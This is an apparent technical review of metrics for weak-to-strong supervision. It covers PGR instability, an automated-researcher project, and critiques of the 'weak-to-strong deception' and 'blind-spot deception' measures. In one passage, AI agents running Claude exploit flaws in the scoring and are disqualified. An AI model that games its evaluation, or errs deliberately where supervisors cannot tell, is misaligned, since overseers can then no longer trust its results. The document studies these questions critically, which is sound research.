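PGR becomes unstable when its denominator, the gap between teacher and ceiling, is small. The Qwen models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF are an extreme case. On that dataset's own test, the teacher scored 87.97%, the student 88.79% and the ceiling 88.05%. The student gained 0.82 points over the teacher and the gap was only 0.08, so the PGR was roughly 1,000%.

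The test had 1,222 pairs, of which the ceiling model got one more right than the teacher, and the student got ten more than the teacher. If the ceiling model had got two fewer pairs right, the same student would have had a PGR of about −1,000%. Accuracy varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points between training runs, several times the gap between the ceiling model and the teacher, so even the sign of this PGR is largely due to chance. The Llama student on the same dataset gained 4.91 points, six times as much, but its PGR was only 146% because its ceiling was 3.36 points above the teacher.

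One such case can distort an average. The mean PGR on familiar data is about 1.4 across the 12 plainly trained students, but 0.6 without the Qwen student on PKU-SafeRLHF.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the teacher outperforms the ceiling. That rule is sensible, but it still allows PGR when the ceiling is only slightly above the teacher. Scores are also hard to compare when the gap is larger. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments on product reviews, one student gained 0.9 points over its teacher and another gained 4.6, yet both had a PGR of about 0.5. To interpret a PGR, readers need the teacher, student and ceiling accuracies, and some idea of how much they vary between runs.

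### A PGR of 0.97

A high PGR can also mislead when the gap between teacher and student is wide. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, reported a nearly perfect PGR on chat preferences in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The models judged which of two chat responses was better, on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The researchers used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, partly because the gap between them was substantial.

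Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing their own methods, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The agents also exploited flaws in the scoring, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, says the researchers detected and disqualified those entries.

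The result shows that poor scores in reward modeling need not reflect a limit on what the student can learn. For these two models and this kind of data, the weak labels and the student's own knowledge were together enough to nearly reach the ceiling. Some of the agents' methods resemble ideas that had failed elsewhere. One method kept only half of the examples, chosen partly by how well their weak labels fitted the student's internal representations, and reached 0.75. EleutherAI had found no benefit from removing a tenth of the data on similar grounds.

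But the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the PGR of each. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set effectively became a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. True labels determined which method won, although the students weren't trained on them, and the winning score is the best of a great many. A person supervising a more capable model would have no such score. A PGR of 0.97 also doesn't rule out copying, because correct answers on items that the ceiling misses can offset it.

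Wen and colleagues then tested two of the methods on new tasks, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method reached 0.94 at checking mathematical solutions and 0.47 at checking code, about twice what human-tuned methods achieved on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's judgments from before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

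The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat responses were more helpful. Anthropic's shorter account calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. It works in steps:

1. Ask the untrained student which of two responses is better, using several prompts and both orders.
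2. Estimate how likely the teacher's label is to be wrong, given the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees.
3. Combine the student's opinion with the teacher's label to get a corrected probability.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, then use its new predictions to repeat the correction.

This method tries to remove the teacher's errors before the student learns them, and it needs a student that already has fairly clear preferences. On Sonnet 4, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues explain that the untrained model's preferences between the responses were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B and did not let it reason first. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents developed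 them on.

Later work with similar agents supports that last point. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents search for ways to reduce problems such as deception and flattery, with several benchmarks for each. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalize.

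## Errors where the teacher is unsure: the claim of weak-to-strong deception

Developers usually want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but these goals conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, presented at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied how a student's harmlessness changes when a second goal competes with its teacher's labels. They found that many of the new mistakes were on items within a strong model's knowledge but outside the teacher's, where a supervisor like the teacher would struggle to notice them. They call this weak-to-strong deception and describe the mistakes as intentional.

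A student that deceives, in Yang and colleagues' sense, could give the right answer but gives a wrong one where the teacher cannot tell the difference. In error copying, by contrast, the wrong answer comes from the teacher's labels.

### How the deception score works

Each test item is a prompt with two responses, and the correct choice is the more harmless one. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to that choice. Yang and colleagues trained the teacher and a copy of the strong model on true labels, and they count a model as knowing an item if its confidence is at least 0.75. This divides the items into four areas: those that both models know, only the teacher knows, only the strong model knows, and neither knows.

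They then trained two students on the same weak labels, one for harmlessness alone and the other for harmlessness plus a conflicting goal. A new error is an item that the first student gets right and the second gets wrong.

deception score = new errors on items that only the strong model knows / all new errors

Suppose the first student gets 100 items right, and the second student gets 20 of those wrong:

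| Who knows the item | Items | New errors | New errors if they fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the teacher | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both models | 60 | 6 | 12 |
| Only the strong model | 25 | 8 | 5 |

The deception score is 8/20, or 0.4. Yang and colleagues argue that new errors should appear in the order of the rows, starting with items that neither model knows. Items that only the strong model knows should come last, because they are the main benefit of weak-to-strong training and the teacher has no control over them.

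### The experiments and their scores

The data were comparisons about harmlessness: 4,000 with true labels for training the teacher and the ceiling, 4,000 for the teacher to label, and 4,000 for testing. The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two larger OPT models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues started with reward models trained on the teacher's soft labels, and created a conflict in two ways:

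- **Explicit conflict.** Whenever the student preferred the harmful response to a training item, an extra term in the loss rewarded it for preferring that response more strongly. The term had a weight of 0.5.
- **Implicit conflict.** The student also trained on 4,000 human-labeled comparisons about helpfulness.

All the deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the teacher. Scores rose as the student became stronger or the teacher weaker. Most students still outperformed their teachers on harmlessness, sometimes even with a conflicting goal, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have missed the pattern.

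Yang and colleagues repeated the test with preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on pairs of responses. The student now saw only which response the teacher preferred, not any probabilities. The scores followed the same pattern with two training algorithms and larger models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. The accuracy results were much less encouraging than for reward models, and students of the two smallest teachers were less accurate than their teachers. A small trial with honesty as the main goal and 400 test items also produced positive scores.

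The pattern held when Yang and colleagues moved the cutoff for counting an item as known to 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85. But they ran each experiment only once, and a score can depend on a small number of errors. With 4,000 test items, a net drop of one percentage point in accuracy amounts to 40 items.

### What the score would be by chance

Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of deception, because they would expect no new errors on items that only the strong model knows. That expectation is too strict. In the invented example, those items make up a quarter of the total, so errors that fell at random would give a score of 0.25. A score such as 0.2 therefore means little until it is compared with the share of items that only the strong model knows.

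Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a similar objection to research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They argue that perfect behavior is not an adequate null hypothesis, because models make mistakes for many ordinary reasons.

The baseline also rises with the capability gap. A stronger model knows more items that the teacher doesn't, so the score should rise even if errors are still distributed at random. To address this, Yang and colleagues compared the scores of three increasingly strong students with the size of the area, using the largest GPT-2 as the teacher. The scores grew faster than the area, particularly under explicit conflict, and they conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

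This is a fair argument against pure chance, although it rests on one teacher and single runs. The area is also measured as a share of all test items, but new errors can occur only on items that the first student got right.

But errors can follow a pattern without being deceptive. A disturbance to training is most likely to flip the student's preference on items where it only just preferred the right response. A student trained on soft labels learns to be unsure where its teacher is unsure, so many of these items will be ones the teacher is unsure about. Almost any disturbance would then cause errors on them.

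In Yang and colleagues' example of deception, a user asks how to steal electricity from a utility company. The teacher's confidence in the harmless response is 0.43, and that of the strong model trained on true labels is 0.99. Without a conflict, the student only just favors the harmless response, with a confidence of 0.53. With the helpfulness data added, its confidence is 0.30. A fairer comparison would use items on which the student trained without the conflict was equally confident, some inside the teacher's blind spot and some outside it.

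The example also shows that the score does not separate deception from copying. At 0.43, the teacher preferred the harmful response, so the student ended up with the teacher's wrong answer, as it would by copying an error, although the weak labels alone had not led it there. The score counts an item as unknown to the teacher whenever the teacher's confidence in the correct answer is below 0.75, even if the teacher is confidently wrong.

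Copying is an even bigger problem for a test that Yang and colleagues ran without a conflict. Among the items that the ceiling got right and a student trained only on weak labels got wrong, they calculated the share that only the strong model knew. This share also rose with the capability gap, which they suggest could be spontaneous deception. They admit the result is ambiguous, because copying wrong weak labels may account for more of a stronger student's errors on items that the strong model knows.

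### How the loss could produce the pattern

Yang and colleagues suggest that soft labels let a student detect the limits of its teacher's knowledge. For the explicit conflict, a calculation not in their paper points to a simpler explanation.

Let q be the teacher's soft label for the correct choice on one training item, and m the student's probability for that choice. When m is below 0.5, the loss is

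−q log m − (1 − q) log(1 − m) − 0.5 log(1 − m)

The first two terms measure the mismatch with the weak label, and the third is the extra reward for preferring the harmful response. Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at m = q/1.5, which is below 0.5 only if q is below 0.75.

If the teacher is 90% confident in the correct choice, q/1.5 is 0.6. A student that starts out preferring the harmful response moves toward 0.6, but once it passes 0.5 the extra term switches off and it continues to 0.9. If the teacher is only 60% confident, the minimum is at 0.4, and the student settles there with the wrong answer. If it had started above 0.5, it would have settled at 0.6.

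Training can therefore correct the student's early mistakes where the teacher's confidence is 0.75 or more and reinforce them where it is lower. Yang and colleagues use the same threshold to define what the teacher knows, so the loss alone can concentrate errors in the cases they count as unknown to the teacher, even if the student has no model of what its teacher knows.

The two numbers match because of the settings. In general, the boundary is (1 + α)/2, where α is the weight of the extra term, so a weight of 0.25 would move it to 0.625. Yang and colleagues found lower deception scores at 0.25, but they tested this only in preference optimization, which uses hard labels from the teacher.

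The calculation treats each training item separately, but a real student fits all of them at once and is scored on new ones. It doesn't cover hard labels or the implicit conflict, which has a different loss, and both of these also produced positive scores. The explicit conflict does have a related effect with hard labels, because its extra term pushes the student toward every wrong weak label and away from every correct one. This strengthens the teacher's errors, all of which lie in the teacher's blind spot.

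### Filtering and intermediate teachers

Removing the teacher's mistakes did not reliably lower the deception scores, although it should help if students learn a teacher's blind spot from its mistakes. Yang and colleagues kept only the items on which the teacher gave the correct label a confidence of at least 0.75, and reduced the helpfulness data to match. In a separate test on reward models, giving less weight to items on which the teacher was unsure also had little effect.

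The filtering result is the paper's best evidence that errors in this area can arise without copying, since the filtered harmlessness data contained no wrong labels. Yang and colleagues think that students may still work out what the teacher knows, perhaps from how much data it supplies on each topic. The errors may instead arise because filtering removes the kinds of items that the teacher finds hard, which leaves the student with little harmlessness training on them to counter the helpfulness data. The deception score is also a share, so it can stay the same even if filtering reduces the number of new errors.

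Adding an intermediate teacher worked better. The original teacher trained a mid-sized model, which then labeled data for Mistral 7B. Compared with direct supervision by the original teacher, this improved accuracy and consistently lowered deception scores. A substantial share of the new errors still fell in the original teacher's blind spot. Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model covers part of that blind spot, which makes it harder for the student to deceive there. But better labels there would also reduce ordinary errors, so the improvement is consistent with either deception or ordinary error.

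### Whether "deception" is the right word

Some definitions of deception do not require intent. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park and colleagues require only that an AI system cause false beliefs in others systematically, as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. A survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), also titled *AI Deception*, does not require intent either, but the receiver must form a mistaken belief and act on it in a way that benefits the system.

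Yang and colleagues' experiments don't meet either definition, because nobody in them forms a belief about the student. The teacher labels the data before the student trains and never sees the student's answers. The experiments also don't show that the student knew the right answer when it made mistakes. The score judges what is known by using a separate model trained on true labels, which was far more confident on the electricity question than the student was.

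Some later papers cite the result without these qualifications. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats weak-to-strong deception as an established phenomenon. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) cites Yang and colleagues for the idea that strong models overfit to a teacher's noisy labels, but this is error copying, which Yang and colleagues did not set out to measure.

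### Confident errors in the blind spot

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, use a different measure called blind-spot deception, which is the share of a student's errors on which the student is confidently wrong and the teacher is unsure. At their main setting, the student's confidence in the correct response must be below 0.25 and the teacher's between 0.25 and 0.75. There is no conflicting goal or ceiling. They describe the measure as a way to find risky errors, not as proof of intent.

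The teacher was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and the student one with 8 billion. The teacher was trained either by supervised finetuning (SFT) on the responses that people preferred or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model. The student learned from the teacher's preferences, either by SFT or by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The study tested all four combinations on two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

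Osooli and colleagues also report a broader score that includes errors on which the teacher is confidently wrong too. Subtracting one score from the other shows how common those shared errors are:

| Teacher → student | PKU-SafeRLHF, teacher unsure | PKU-SafeRLHF, both confidently wrong | HH-RLHF, teacher unsure | HH-RLHF, both confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT → SFT | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.115 |
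| SFT → RLAIF | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.162 | 0.076 |
| RLHF → SFT | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.092 |
| RLHF → RLAIF | 0.457 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.227 |

Blind-spot deception ranged from 0.002 to 0.457, and only two of the eight scores were above 0.1. In six of the eight settings, the student was confidently wrong more often when the teacher was confidently wrong than when the teacher was unsure. Those shared errors look more like copying than deception, though two models can also make the same mistake independently.

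The highest score came from an RLHF-trained teacher on one dataset and an SFT-trained teacher on the other. The student was RLAIF-trained in both cases. Osooli and colleagues infer that a teacher's training method affects where its blind spots lie, but that neither method is safer in general.

All of these scores should be treated with caution because the students were wrong on between 47% and 56% of the 5,000 test pairs, about as often as random guessing would be. Osooli and colleagues measured confidence by comparing the probabilities the student assigned to the words of each response, and this comparison evidently had little to do with people's preferences. A student can be confidently wrong by this measure simply because it assigns a higher probability to one style of writing.

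Osooli and colleagues also looked for a warning sign and found that students whose confidence had higher variance tended to have more blind-spot deception. The rank correlation was 0.929 across the eight settings, and 0.893 without the most extreme one. They call this exploratory because the sample is small.

The link is also partly mathematical, because a student whose confidence always stays near 0.5 can't be confidently wrong, and among students that are right about half the time, those with more extreme confidence tend to make more confident errors. But variance doesn't explain everything. On HH-RLHF, the student with the highest variance had less than half the blind-spot deception of the student with the next highest. A separate table in the paper lists a spread of confidence for the student that scored 0.457 that is impossibly narrow given its number of confident errors, so the rows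 of that table are probably out of order.

Each measure can show something the other cannot. Yang and colleagues compare two students that differ only in whether they had a conflicting goal, so they can attribute new errors to that goal, except for any caused by randomness in single runs. Their ceiling also shows that a strong model could have got the items right. But their score counts students that are only slightly wrong, and it combines items where the teacher was unsure with items where it was confidently wrong.

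Osooli and colleagues separate unsure teachers from confidently wrong ones, and exclude mild errors. The electricity example would not count, because the student's confidence of 0.30 is above their cutoff. Their measure is also easier to compute, since it needs only the two models' confidence and the true labels for the test items. But without a comparison student, it cannot be used to tell what caused an error, and without a ceiling, it may include errors that no amount of correct training would have fixed.
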